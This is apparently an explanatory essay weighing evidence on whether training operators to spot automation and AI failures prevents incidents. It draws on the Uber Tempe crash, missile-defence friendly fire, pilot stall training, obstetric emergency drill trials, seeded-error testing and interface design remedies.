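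The 2018 experiment gives limited support for such a skill. Varied practice helped greatly with a new landing that depended on the same physics as the exercises, but it helped little, if at all, with the unrelated airspeed fault. An engine failure affects an aircraft the same way from year to year, but an update can change both the errors an AI system makes and the signs of those errors. The large benefit on the new landing is therefore a poor guide to how much varied practice would help operators with the next version of a chatbot.

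The pilot experiments also provide little evidence about noticing silent failures. In the stall experiments, the controls shook to warn the pilot, and even in the 2018 test the aircraft became hard to control. A physician who reads a fluent but wrong diagnosis gets no such signal and may not be surprised until a test result contradicts it, perhaps days later.

Finally, lessons about particular faults can go out of date, as with the chatbot course. Landman and colleagues give the example of pilots who need time to adapt to a new type of aircraft because its procedures differ slightly from those they have practised. An airline knows when a pilot changes aircraft, but a loan officer may not be told that an update has changed which applicants her program misjudges.

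## Do drills reduce incidents in practice?

The experiments described so far measured performance on test cases or in simulators. To find out whether training prevents incidents, researchers would have to compare real injuries or losses among trained and untrained operators, which none of these experiments did.

Records from real workplaces come closer to answering this question, but none of those discussed here isolates the effect of training operators to recognise AI failures and take over. They include a crash investigation, a comparison of two missile systems and the accident record before and after a change in pilot training. Hospitals have tested emergency drills in randomised trials, but those drills do not involve automation.

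### A trained test driver in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was driving itself with experimental software. A test driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency.

The Tempe driver's training resembled the syllabus that AVSC published the following year. According to the NTSB, Uber's programme lasted at least three weeks and took place in the classroom, on a closed course and on public roads. On the closed course, trainees encountered motorised dummies standing in for pedestrians, and learned to look out for people crossing away from a crosswalk. They also learned the software's limits, and to keep their hands just above the wheel and one foot above the brake. They had to pass written and driving tests. The Tempe driver had also attended refresher classes,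 and had completed the route 73 times in automated mode since her training.

Uber had therefore trained her for almost exactly this emergency, and the NTSB ruled out a lack of knowledge as a factor in the crash. But a television show was streaming on her phone throughout the trip, and she spent nearly a third of the trip looking down towards it. She looked down again about six seconds before the car hit the woman, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to respond. Her skill in braking and steering made no difference because she noticed the danger too late to use it.

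Uber could have discovered her habit, because its cars had cameras facing the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, and usually only after somebody had reported a possible violation. Even these few checks identified 18 drivers who had broken the phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. Uber retrained nine of them and dismissed the other nine. Investigators found no evidence that anyone had watched recordings of the Tempe driver before the crash. About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped sending a second person in each car. The NTSB named the driver's distraction as the probable cause, and listed ineffective oversight and inadequate measures against complacency among the contributing factors.

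The crash shows that an operator can complete a serious course, pass its tests and still fail to watch the system, but not that the course was useless. A crash investigation starts from a failure, so it leaves out the trips on which a trained driver took over in time. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's cars in automated mode. In one, a test driver took control to avoid a head-on collision, and the car hit something else instead. Such a list would probably leave out takeovers that prevented any incident. Uber also had no untrained test drivers for comparison.

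If Uber's crashes became rarer after it resumed testing in December 2018, nobody could tell how much of the improvement came from its expanded training, because the company had made several other changes by then. It had brought back the second crew member, installed a camera system that sounds a chime when the driver looks away for several seconds, changed the software, left the car manufacturer's emergency braking switched on, and cut the top speed from 45 to 25 mph.

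### The Patriot and Aegis missile systems

Comparing organisations that use similar systems but train their operators differently can show more than a single crash can. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) compares two American missile defence systems, the Army's Patriot and the Navy's Aegis. Both are older, conventional automation that tracks aircraft and missiles by radar. In their most automated mode, they can fire without an order, while an operator watches and can stop them.

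The Army's guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot. Critics said Patriot training emphasised "rote drills versus the exercise of high-level judgment". During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it mistook coalition aircraft for enemies, and three people died. In some of the incidents the system was not in its fully automatic mode, and an operator made a commission error by confirming a target that the system had misidentified.

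The Navy leaves more of the decision to people. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, even when its Aegis combat system could do so itself. But in 1988 the crew of the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, killing nearly 300 people. Aegis had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian and climbing, but the crew reported that it was military and descending.

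Kahn and colleagues conclude that an organisation's training and rules can make operators more or less inclined to trust a system, and that neither approach rules out disasters. The second conclusion is safe, because both organisations had a disaster. The first is harder to establish from these cases. The *Vincennes* crew was under extreme stress because it was fighting Iranian ships at the time. A 2005 review also found fault with Patriot's operating rules, displays and software, so training was at most one cause among several. Nobody can calculate an error rate for either approach without knowing how many aircraft the operators identified correctly.

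Some of the evidence that the Navy taught its crews to be sceptical is also too late to show what the crew of the *Vincennes* had learned, because it comes from a 1991 training manual, three years after the shootdown. Under the manual, crews were to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct identification signal, a rule that teaches distrust of the equipment but not caution about firing.

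The Patriot case gives employers a reason to examine what they reward in drills. If operators get good marks for confirming targets quickly, they may learn to confirm whatever the system proposes.

### Stall accidents before and after the Colgan crash

Pilot training provides a clearer example of a drill that taught the wrong response. On 12 February 2009, Colgan Air Flight 3407 crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When the controls shook to warn of a stall, the captain pulled the nose up instead of lowering it.

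In Aviation Week's *Negative Stall Training*, Roger Cox, a former airline pilot and NTSB investigator, describes the old stall exercise. Simulators could not reproduce a real stall, so pilots practised responding to the warning. To pass, they had to recover without losing altitude, which they did by adding power and carefully controlling the nose. The exercise became so predictable that everybody could do it well. Cox argues that the captain's response was consistent with the goal he had learned in training, which was to hold altitude. Cox calls this negative training, which unintentionally teaches something false and can make flying less safe.

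The exercise also left out the handover from the autopilot. Pilots were good at it, but it started with them already in control and expecting the warning. In Flight Safety Foundation's *Rebuilding Stall Defenses* (2010), airline captain David McKenney says that almost all the stall events under review began with the autopilot flying the approach to landing. Yet very few pilots, if any, had practised a stall with the autopilot on.

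The Federal Aviation Administration published new guidance in 2012 and changed the training rules in 2013. Cox's verdict on whether the reforms worked for the airlines is "unequivocally 'yes'". He counts stall accidents involving four large jets and 16 turboprops in the United States from 1996 to 2008. He says no airline pilot has had an accident by mishandling a stall since 2009, although he mentions a regional jet that stalled because of ice just before touching down in 2014.

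The fall in accidents was large, but it began too early for the new rules to explain all of it. At the earlier rate of about 1.5 accidents a year (20 in 13 years), there would have been about six between the Colgan crash and the new rules in 2013, but there were none. Some airlines may have changed their training before the rules required it, and every pilot would have heard about the crash. *A Sociotechnical Systems Analysis of Aircraft Aerodynamic Stall Events* reports that surprise became a mandatory part of stall training only in 2019. The United States also introduced stricter rules on airline pilots' experience and rest in 2013 and 2014, so it is hard to credit the later record to stall training alone.

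The two counts may not cover the same operators either. Cox does not say how many of the 16 turboprops belonged to the kind of airline that has had no accidents since 2009. He separately counts charter and other small commercial operators, which have had 17 stall accidents since 2010. If many of the earlier turboprops belonged to operators like these, the fall in airline accidents is smaller than it looks.

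Two incidents provide more specific evidence. In 2012 and 2013, before the new training, regional airline pilots failed to recognise a stall and pulled back on the controls, though in both cases they eventually recovered. Aviation Week mentions no later airline case of this error. The new course targeted this error specifically, while better rest or more experience would reduce many kinds of mistake, so the lack of later reported cases counts in the course's favour, although two incidents are very few to judge from.

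The old exercise is a warning for employers who train operators of AI systems. If a company scores its remote agents on how fast they answer a driverless car's questions, it may teach them to answer before they have looked properly. Their scores would rise, as the pilots' did, and the company would have no reason to suspect a problem until an agent wrongly told a car it could pass a school bus.

### Emergency drills on maternity wards

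Maternity wards offer a better test of whether drills can reduce harm at all. Serious emergencies in childbirth, like failures of a good AI system, are rare and leave little time to respond. Unlike most companies, hospitals also record the outcome of almost every case.

PROMPT (Practical Obstetric Multi-Professional Training) began at Southmead Hospital in Bristol in 2000. Midwives, obstetricians, anaesthetists and other staff practise emergencies together, using patient actors and mannequins. One is shoulder dystocia, in which the baby's head is out but a shoulder is stuck behind the mother's pelvis. Pulling too hard can damage the brachial plexus, the nerves that control the arm, so staff practise manoeuvres that free the shoulder.

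*Practical obstetric multi-professional training (PROMPT)* (Papageorgiou, Brodowski and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence, including the results Tim Draycott and his colleagues reported from Bristol. The Apgar score in the table rates a newborn's condition from 0 to 10.

| Outcome in Bristol | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Low Apgar score five minutes after birth | 73 of 8,430 babies (0.87%) | 49 of 11,030 babies (0.44%) |
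| Brain damage from lack of oxygen | 23 of 8,430 babies (0.27%) | 15 of 11,030 babies (0.14%) |
| Nerve injury after shoulder dystocia | 39 of 324 cases (12.0%) | 10 of 262 cases (3.8%) |

The review's text gives different figures for nerve injuries, a fall from 9.3% to 2.3%, but the rate fell by at least two thirds either way. At the old rate, about 96 of the 11,030 babies born after the training would have had low Apgar scores, nearly twice as many as did.

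However, the percentage of emergencies that end in injury can mislead, because training may change how many emergencies staff record. Suppose midwives learn to recognise mild cases of shoulder dystocia that they used to overlook. The number of recorded cases rises, and the share with an injury falls even if the number of injured babies stays the same. This may have happened at Hannover Medical School in Germany, where Papageorgiou and several of his co-authors work. Recorded shoulder dystocia rose from 0.27% to 0.50% of births after PROMPT. Nerve injuries fell from 7 of 48 cases to 1 of 23, a difference that was not statistically significant.

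In Bristol, changes in recording do not explain the result. Staff recorded shoulder dystocia in 2.0% of births both before the training and in the first years after it. Nerve injuries also fell as a share of all births, from about 25 per 10,000 to 8, and then to 5 in 2009–2012. Evaluations of training for AI operators need the same check. Operators who have learned to recognise failures will probably report more of them, so the number of harmful incidents per 1,000 shifts is a better measure than the share of reported failures that ended in harm.

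But Bristol had no comparison group, and neonatal care may have improved for other reasons. A hospital that invents a course is also likely to have unusually committed staff. The protocol of the Scottish trial, *THISTLE*, gives this as a reason for testing PROMPT beyond the hospitals that had adopted it early and enthusiastically.

### The randomised trial in Scotland

The trial began in March 2014 with 12 Scottish maternity units. Researchers randomly assigned four units to each of three starting dates, six months apart. Four staff members from each unit attended a two-day course, then trained their colleagues. In this stepped-wedge design, every unit eventually receives the training. Until the last group starts, researchers can compare trained and untrained units over the same months.

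In Lenguerrand, Winter and colleagues' *Effect of hands-on interprofessional simulation training for local emergencies in Scotland*, the share of babies with a low Apgar score rose from 1.32% before the training to 1.59% after it, among 87,204 births. This rise alone does not show that the training did harm. In a staggered trial, births after training come later on average than births before it, so a general upward trend in low scores could also produce a rise.

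The researchers therefore adjusted for the trend and reported odds ratios. An odds ratio below 1 means low scores were less common with training. Because low scores were rare, the odds ratio is close to the rate of low scores with training divided by the rate without it.

| Comparison | Odds ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|
| Bristol, before and after (calculated from the counts above) | 0.51 (0.36 to 0.73) |
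| Scotland, by the starting dates the researchers assigned | 0.79 (0.63 to 1.01) |
| Scotland, by the dates on which units actually started | 1.01 (0.84 to 1.22) |

The first Scottish result is compatible with a useful benefit, though probably not one as large as Bristol's, and the second suggests no benefit. The second analysis classified births by whether the unit had actually begun training, so if training had caused the lower rate in the first, its effect should have looked stronger in the second, but it disappeared. This comparison is not conclusive, because units that chose their own starting date may have differed in other ways from those that kept to the schedule. But babies did not do better in units that had been using the course for longer, which is further evidence against an effect.

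Papageorgiou and colleagues list the trial under worsened outcomes. The unadjusted rates did worsen, but neither adjusted analysis found clear evidence of harm. Lenguerrand and colleagues conclude that the training, as the units carried it out, had no effect on low Apgar scores. This conclusion is more credible because the co-authors included Draycott and several others who had studied PROMPT in Bristol and had good reason to hope it would succeed.

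### Why the results differed

The Scottish units may not have trained their staff as fully as Bristol did. Two of the 12 units never introduced the course. Others left out the session on monitoring the baby's heartbeat, and several left out shoulder dystocia, the emergency with the best results in Bristol. The share of staff trained also matters, because a woman in labour gets little benefit from the course if the midwife on duty has not taken it. The researchers could not measure this share in each unit, but thought it unlikely that units had reached 90–95% within a year, the level in earlier successful programmes.

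If this explanation is right, the drills work but hospitals find them hard to introduce. Alternatively, something else may have caused part of Bristol's improvement, such as better monitoring or staff's general attention to safety. Both explanations may be partly right. Scotland was running other maternity programmes at the same time, including one on monitoring the baby's heartbeat. If these helped the untrained units too, they would have reduced the difference the trial was designed to detect.

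The measured effect of drills also depends on the outcome chosen. A baby can have a low Apgar score for many reasons, and a drill can prevent only some of them. Injuries after shoulder dystocia are much more closely linked to what staff practise. In TOSTI, a randomised Dutch trial, team training roughly halved injuries to babies from shoulder dystocia (odds ratio 0.50, 95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.99). The interval only just excludes no effect, but the result agrees with Bristol's and does not depend on comparing outcomes before and after training.

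The Dutch trial also found that women in the trained group more often received large blood transfusions or drastic treatment for bleeding, such as removal of the womb. The researchers thought the training had encouraged more active treatment, and they left severe bleeding out of their combined measure of harm. They may be right, but leaving it out makes the training look better. If trained operators shut down an AI system more often, their employer would likewise have to find out whether they were preventing harm or interrupting a system that was working properly.

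Course content may also explain some differences between programmes. Siassakos, Crofts and colleagues report in *The active components of effective training in obstetric emergencies* that general teamwork courses adapted from aviation did not improve babies' outcomes, while courses on obstetric emergencies that included teamwork did. This finding comes from comparing different hospitals, not from an experiment, but it fits the road-image experiment, in which lessons on one system's weak spots seemed to help.

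The randomised evidence across all medical emergencies is thin. A Cochrane review of 11 trials, which Papageorgiou and colleagues summarise, found that interactive training may make little or no difference to patients' survival, and rated the certainty of the evidence as low. It is reasonable to believe that drills can prevent a specific injury when they teach a specific manoeuvre and nearly all staff repeat them, but there is much less reason to expect that buying a course will by itself reduce incidents.

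Maternity drills also leave out the hardest part of supervising an AI system, which is noticing a silent failure after hours in which nothing went wrong. In shoulder dystocia, the staff are already watching and can see that the baby's head is out but the body is not following. PROMPT is therefore better evidence about whether training helps people diagnose a problem and act on it than about whether it helps them notice one.

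### How many shifts a study would need

An employer could try to repeat the Scottish trial with operators of AI systems and count incidents. But incidents may be far rarer than low Apgar scores, which affected about 15 babies in every 1,000.

Suppose an incident happens once in 10,000 shifts and training reduces the rate by 30%. Half of the operators take the course and half do not. The number of shifts needed in each group is approximately

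n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ is the incident rate without training and p₂ the rate with it. The value of z₁ is 1.96, which limits the risk of finding a difference by chance to 5%. The value of z₂ is 0.84, which gives the study 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. With p₁ = 0.0001 and p₂ = 0.00007, this gives

n = 7.84 × 0.00017 / 0.00003² ≈ 1.5 million shifts per group.

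A company with 1,000 operators who each work 220 shifts a year would need more than 13 years to collect the 3 million shifts, and it would have replaced the AI system many times by then. The study would still record only about 150 incidents in one group and 100 in the other. If training reduced incidents by only 15%, the study would need about 6.4 million shifts per group, because halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of shifts needed.

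A smaller study that finds no difference therefore provides little evidence against training. Nor does a small company learn much if it trains everyone and then has no incidents for a year. With 50 operators, it would expect about one incident a year without training, and would often have none by luck. A year with none would be remarkable for a company with 220,000 shifts, which would expect 22 incidents without training.

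Counting more frequent events greatly reduces the number of shifts a study needs. If near misses occur once in 100 shifts and training reduces them by 30%, the same formula gives about 14,700 shifts per group. The company with 1,000 operators could collect these in about seven weeks. However, a near miss is counted only if somebody notices and reports it, and trained operators may report more of them, as the maternity staff in Hannover may have done with mild emergencies.

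### Seeded errors at work

Seeded errors avoid the reporting problem because the employer knows when each one occurs. Airports use them to test the staff who screen luggage. Software inserts the image of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener presses a button if she sees a threat. The software then displays a message identifying the image as a test, whether she caught it or missed it. The airport can measure what share of these weapons each screener catches, even if no passenger ever tries to bring a real one on board.

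A bank could do something similar with the loan officers who supervise an AI program:

1. It collects past applications for which it has established the right decision.
2. It attaches wrong recommendations to some of them, of the kinds that the program really makes.
3. It mixes these applications with the officers' ordinary work, at a rate of perhaps one in 200.
4. If an officer accepts a wrong recommendation, the bank's software stops the case before it affects anybody.
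5. The bank also has a specialist review a sample of the recommendations that officers overruled, to find out how often the program had been right.

The numbers become manageable. Suppose untrained officers catch 60% of seeded errors and trained officers catch 75%. With these rates, the formula gives

n = 7.84 × (0.60 × 0.40 + 0.75 × 0.25) / 0.15² ≈ 150 seeded errors per group.

This assumes that the trials are independent, which holds if each officer meets only one error. Testing one officer on ten errors provides less information than testing ten officers on one error each, because a careful officer tends to catch most of them and a careless officer few. Researchers allow for this by multiplying the sample size, n, by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of errors per officer and ρ measures how similar one officer's results are to each other. With ten errors per officer and ρ = 0.1, the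 factor is 1.9, so the bank needs about 285 errors, or 29 officers, in each group. An officer who handles 100 applications a day would meet ten seeded errors in about a month.

The bank would then know whether the course improved detection during real work, when officers are busy and do not know which cases are tests. It would still have to assume a link between detection and losses. A rise in detection from 60% to 75% reduces the share of missed errors from 40% to 25%, a fall of 37.5%. If 80% of the bank's incidents come from errors that an officer could catch, incidents should fall by about 30%. They would fall by less if real errors were harder to spot than the seeded ones, or if officers noticed an error but still made the wrong decision.

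Seeded errors can also distort what they measure. The road-scene experiments suggest that people look harder when they expect frequent errors, so the bank should keep seeded errors as rare as is practical. It should also withhold feedback from both groups until the comparison is over, because feedback on each error would give the untrained officers failure-exposure training too.

AVSC rules out deliberately injecting faults on public roads, since a test driver who missed one could kill somebody. A remote agent is easier to test because a wrong answer in a drill wouldn't move a real car. The company could send her a recording of a stopped school bus as if it came from a car waiting for an answer, and ask whether the bus had its signals on.

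### Introducing training in stages

Employers who plan to train everyone can still create a comparison group by staggering the start dates, as the Scottish trial did. *The thistle study* (Lenguerrand, MacLennan and colleagues, 2013) argues that this design suits measures that people expect to help, and that it makes a large rollout easier to organise.

A company with 12 control centres could randomly choose four to begin the course in January, four in July and four the following January. It should give every centre each software update on the same day, so that an improvement in the AI is not mistaken for an effect of the course.

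The Scottish experience suggests that the company should keep to the assigned dates, deliver the same core exercises at every centre and record which operators have completed them. Otherwise a disappointing result could mean either that the drills do not work or that too few people did them. The company should also place seeded errors at every centre from the beginning, including those still waiting for the course, to see whether detection improves when training starts.

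Staggering the training does not make incidents more common, so one company would usually still have too few to measure an effect. Several companies could pool their results if they agreed on what counts as an incident and on the main content of the course. Operators at roughly 14 companies with 1,000 operators each would work a total of 3 million shifts a year. Pooling may be harder to arrange than the training, because the companies would have to share unflattering data with competitors.

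## Is training or system design the better remedy?

An employer that has seeded errors in its operators' work can also use them to compare a training course with a change to the system. A bank might randomly divide its loan officers into four groups. One takes a course on the program's errors, one gets a screen that marks doubtful recommendations, one gets both and one gets neither. All four then face the same seeded errors.

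Comparing the course with the screen could show which works better, but the bank needs the group that gets neither to learn whether either one helps. It also needs the group that gets both to learn whether the screen still helps officers who have taken the course. The bank should count how often officers overrule correct recommendations, and repeat the test some months later, because the effect of a course can fade while the screen stays in place.

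### An experiment with all four groups

The road-image experiment by Mozannar and colleagues had all four groups. Its lessons and on-screen recommendations contained the same rules about when to use the AI's answer, so it compared two ways of presenting the same information.

| Preparation | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | – | 7.8 |
| Lessons | +5.4 | 5.9 |
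| On-screen recommendations | +4.2 | 8.7 |
| Both | +2.7 | 7.6 |

Lessons did 1.2 points better than recommendations, with a margin of error of about 4.4 points either way, so the experiment does not show which remedy is better. Neither remedy helped on the exam questions.

Using both remedies together raised accuracy by only 2.7 points, compared with the 9.6 points expected from adding their separate effects. The shortfall of 6.9 points has a margin of error of about 6 points. People may have stopped applying what they had learned once they saw recommendations on the screen. They chose the AI's answer for 25.5% of images after the lessons alone, and for 66.5% when they also had recommendations. However, this explanation does not account for why people who had only the recommendations chose the AI's answer for just 21.4% of images.

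The experiment shows that a four-group comparison is feasible, but the participants were not professional operators, so it does not show which remedy a hospital or a bank should choose.

In the student experiment by Skitka and colleagues, instructing participants also did more than displaying the word "Verify" on the screen. A general reminder to verify does not indicate which of the system's instructions is wrong.

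### A traffic light for trained physicians

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint from June 2026, tested a signal that gives such a clue. Seventy-two physicians, all trained in AI beforehand, worked through six written cases. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers had put serious errors into three of these recommendations.

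The researchers randomly assigned the physicians to see the recommendations alone or with two additions. One was ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical tests, as a reminder that it makes mistakes. The other was a traffic light with a numerical rating for each recommendation. According to the trial's registration, the light worked as follows:

1. Three language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1, each rated their confidence in the recommendation.
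2. The software averaged the three ratings.
3. The light was red if the average was below ChatGPT's usual accuracy, orange if it was higher but below 100%, and green only at 100%.

Suppose ChatGPT's usual accuracy is 80%. Ratings of 90%, 70% and 50% average 70%, which gives a red light. Ratings of 100%, 100% and 50% average 83%, which gives an orange one, despite one model's low rating. Averaging reduces the influence of a single badly calibrated model, but it can also hide a low rating from the only model that detected the error. The three ratings were also not fully independent of the advice, because GPT-5.1 was rating a recommendation that ChatGPT-5.1 had produced.

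Physicians who saw the additions scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). The graders did not know which group each physician was in. In the earlier trial in Pakistan, flawed advice had lowered scores by 14.0 points, so a gain of this size might offset about half of such a loss. The comparison is rough because the trials used different versions of ChatGPT.

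Every physician had taken a course, so the trial shows what a signal adds to training but not whether a signal could replace training. The 7.6-point gain was also measured across all six cases, so some of it may come from physicians making better use of correct advice.

The trial also cannot separate the effect of the traffic light from that of the accuracy figure. *Engaging with AI* (2025) found that displaying the AI's confidence helped people follow correct advice and reject wrong advice, but that people who saw a chart of the AI's past performance still tended to follow it when it was wrong. This hints that the traffic light may have contributed more than the accuracy figure.

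The signal may also work less well on a chatbot's own mistakes than on errors researchers insert. An inserted error contradicts what a good model would normally answer, so other models have a fair chance of noticing it. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, perhaps because a rare disease looks like a common one, the other models may make the same mistake and rate the advice highly. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* warns of such correlated errors when one AI system evaluates another, and of models favouring their own output.

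Confidence ratings are a weak basis in any case. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that a language model's uncertainty is still hard to calculate reliably. In a test described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, Gemini 3 Pro gave the most correct answers, but Claude Fable 5 did best once the scoring penalised confident mistakes.

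### A box on the X-ray and a deleted record

A radiology experiment published in 2023 tested two simpler changes. Radiologists read the same 90 chest X-rays in four sessions, at least a month apart, and decided whether each patient needed a follow-up scan. They had no AI in the first session. In the other three, they saw results that they believed came from AI programs but that the researchers had made up. Twelve results were wrong. Four showed a cancer as normal, and eight showed a healthy patient as abnormal. The analysis covers five radiologists because a sixth had seen through the cover story.

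The researchers told the radiologists that the AI's result would either stay in the patient's file or be deleted. In one session, a box also marked the suspicious area whenever the AI called an X-ray abnormal. The error rates on the 12 X-rays were:

| Condition | Cancers missed | Healthy patients sent for a scan |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| AI result kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| AI result deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
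| AI result kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

The box significantly reduced missed cancers, and the belief that the result would be deleted significantly reduced unnecessary scans. The other two improvements were not significant. Even with either change, the radiologists did far worse on these X-rays than they had without AI.

In the session with boxes, radiologists missed fewer cancers even on X-rays that the AI had wrongly called normal and so left without a box. The researchers suggest that boxes saved effort on other images, leaving more attention for these. But the session with boxes always came last, so familiarity with the X-rays may also have helped. Five radiologists reading four cancers make 20 readings per session, so the drop in misses from 33.0% to 20.7% corresponds to only two or three readings.

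The experiment had no trained group, so it can't show whether a course would have done better, but it does show that a cheap change can matter. A hospital can add a box or change its record-keeping without taking staff off a shift.

### How much time a driver gets

For drivers, an obvious design change is to issue the takeover request earlier. Liang and colleagues, who reviewed 100 articles, treat the time budget as something engineers choose, and define it as the driver's predicted takeover time plus a buffer for getting the car under control. Many experiments use seven seconds, which some researchers consider too short. Recommended budgets range from 5 to 15 seconds. In the studies Liang and colleagues compared, the buffer averages 6.00 seconds on top of a takeover time of 2.65 seconds.

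The average response time is a poor basis for the time budget, because most drivers respond fairly quickly but some take much longer. A carmaker that plans for the average driver leaves the slowest ones without enough time.

An earlier takeover request probably gives drivers more spare time than a training course does, and it also helps drivers who have never taken a course. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues, which the review cites, drivers who had 3 seconds to take over did so after an average of 2.07 seconds. When they had 7 seconds, they took 2.98, so the four extra seconds left them about three more to spare. The takeover courses tested on new drivers in China saved about 0.85 seconds, though the experiments differ too much for a precise comparison.

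The car has to detect the problem early enough, though. At 120 km/h it covers about 33 metres per second, so a seven-second warning requires the car to recognise the problem 233 metres away, and a ten-second warning 333 metres away. This is easy for a motorway exit on the map but much harder for an object on the road.

A takeover request can also come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. Liang and colleagues therefore propose that results improve as the time budget grows, then slowly get worse. They have not measured this pattern and call for experiments to test it. They argue that the car should ideally use cameras and sensors in the pedals and steering wheel to predict how long each driver needs, then set the time budget to match.

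Giving drivers more time to respond to a takeover request does not help with silent failures, in which the car makes no request. Drivers then have to recognise the danger themselves, and the computer course by Roberts and Ebadi taught them to do this.

Design can still help by monitoring the driver instead of the road. The camera system that Uber installed after the Tempe crash deals with a distracted driver more directly than further training would. But the Ford driver in San Antonio received two alerts to watch the road in the half minute before the crash, and he still hit the stationary car.

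### What each remedy costs

The main risk of training is that it makes operators too suspicious of the AI, as in the example of 1,000 recommendations. Training can also take their attention away from other work, as it did for the trained drivers in China.

Training does not clearly slow decisions. In the road-image experiment, people who had taken the lessons needed about two seconds less per image than people with neither remedy, while people who had only the on-screen recommendations, which take time to read, needed about one second more.

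The main risk of a warning is that operators rely on it too much, but operators who check many false warnings may also start to ignore all warnings. Suppose a signal marks 80% of wrong recommendations and 10% of right ones. In a trial where half of the recommendations are wrong, 89% of its warnings are justified. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, it marks 40 wrong ones and 95 right ones, so only 30% of its warnings are justified.

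The operator may also stop checking recommendations that have no warning. With this signal she would then miss ten errors, still fewer than the 30 she missed before her course in the earlier example. But if the signal is based on models that share the system's mistakes, it might mark only 15 of the 50 errors. If she checked only the marked cases, she would catch at most 15, fewer than the 20 she caught without training or a signal.

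More information on the screen can have a similar effect. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), people with a richer interface followed 77.4% of correct AI recommendations, compared with 67.8% for people with a plainer one. But they also overruled fewer of the wrong ones, 35.4% compared with 43.8%. The ability to tell correct recommendations from wrong ones, measured by d′, was low in both groups, at 0.38 with the richer interface and 0.31 with the plainer one. The richer interface mainly made people more trusting, just as the course in the example mainly made the operator more suspicious. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that explanations of the AI's reasoning do not consistently reduce automation bias either, and sometimes increase trust in wrong advice.

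A more promising change is to make checking easier. The same review reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify. If showing the relevant kidney results and other medicines beside each recommendation cut the pharmacist's checks from two minutes to 20 seconds each, she could check all 200 prescriptions in 67 minutes instead of 6 hours and 40 minutes, though she would still need to know what to look for.

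On this evidence, design is the better first remedy when the system can detect the problem in time or when operators have no time to check. Training matters most for silent failures, because the operator may be the only one who can notice them.

### Who gets the blame

Training can also change who is held responsible. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who is blamed when an automated system they had little control over fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology and the company behind it, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by absorbing the force of a crash.

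Critics can object that certifying operators makes it easier to blame them for accidents they could not have prevented. Suppose a car asks its driver to take over one second before a crash, which is too late for any training to help. If she is untrained, her lawyer can argue that nobody prepared her, but if she has a certificate, the manufacturer can reply that she had proved she could take over.

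Liang and colleagues see a similar problem with time budgets. If the budget was too short, the design may be at fault, but the driver may also have been unprepared. They expect such disputes to depend heavily on the data the car records, which were incomplete in San Antonio.

Operators may accept the blame themselves. Most of the trainee family doctors interviewed in Germany for *Artificial intelligence and clinical reasoning* said responsibility for clinical decisions stayed with the physician. Three of them also described cases in which a chatbot's answer had risked influencing them strongly.

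The threat of blame does not reliably improve checking either. In an experiment with airline pilots and conventional automation, Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that making pilots accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who felt accountable of their own accord checked more and made fewer errors, but they may already have been more conscientious. In the radiology experiment, readers were more likely to accept the AI's false alarms when they thought its result would stay on file. The researchers suspect that agreeing seemed safer than leaving a record of disagreement. The threat of blame may therefore make operators more likely to accept the AI errors that training is supposed to help them catch.

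The reply to the objection is that an operator's authority is not a safeguard unless she is also competent. An employer can put an untrained operator in charge and blame her as easily as a trained one, and she will catch fewer of the failures that people can catch. The failure that led to the Tempe crash was one that a person could have caught, because an attentive driver would have had time to respond. Article 26 of the EU AI Act likewise requires overseers to have competence and training as well as authority.

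The reply is convincing for failures that a competent operator could catch, but the objection holds for the rest. Certification tests could help distinguish the two kinds of failure. Suppose 20 certified drivers each get three seconds' warning of a stationary truck in a simulator, and 17 of them crash. The manufacturer then has evidence that three seconds is too short, and it can hardly blame the next driver who crashes on the road after the same warning. If 19 of the 20 stop in time, it has better grounds for asking what that driver was doing. Certificates would therefore have to record which failures the operator had faced and how much warning she had received. The public summary of the new certificate for test drivers doesn't list either.
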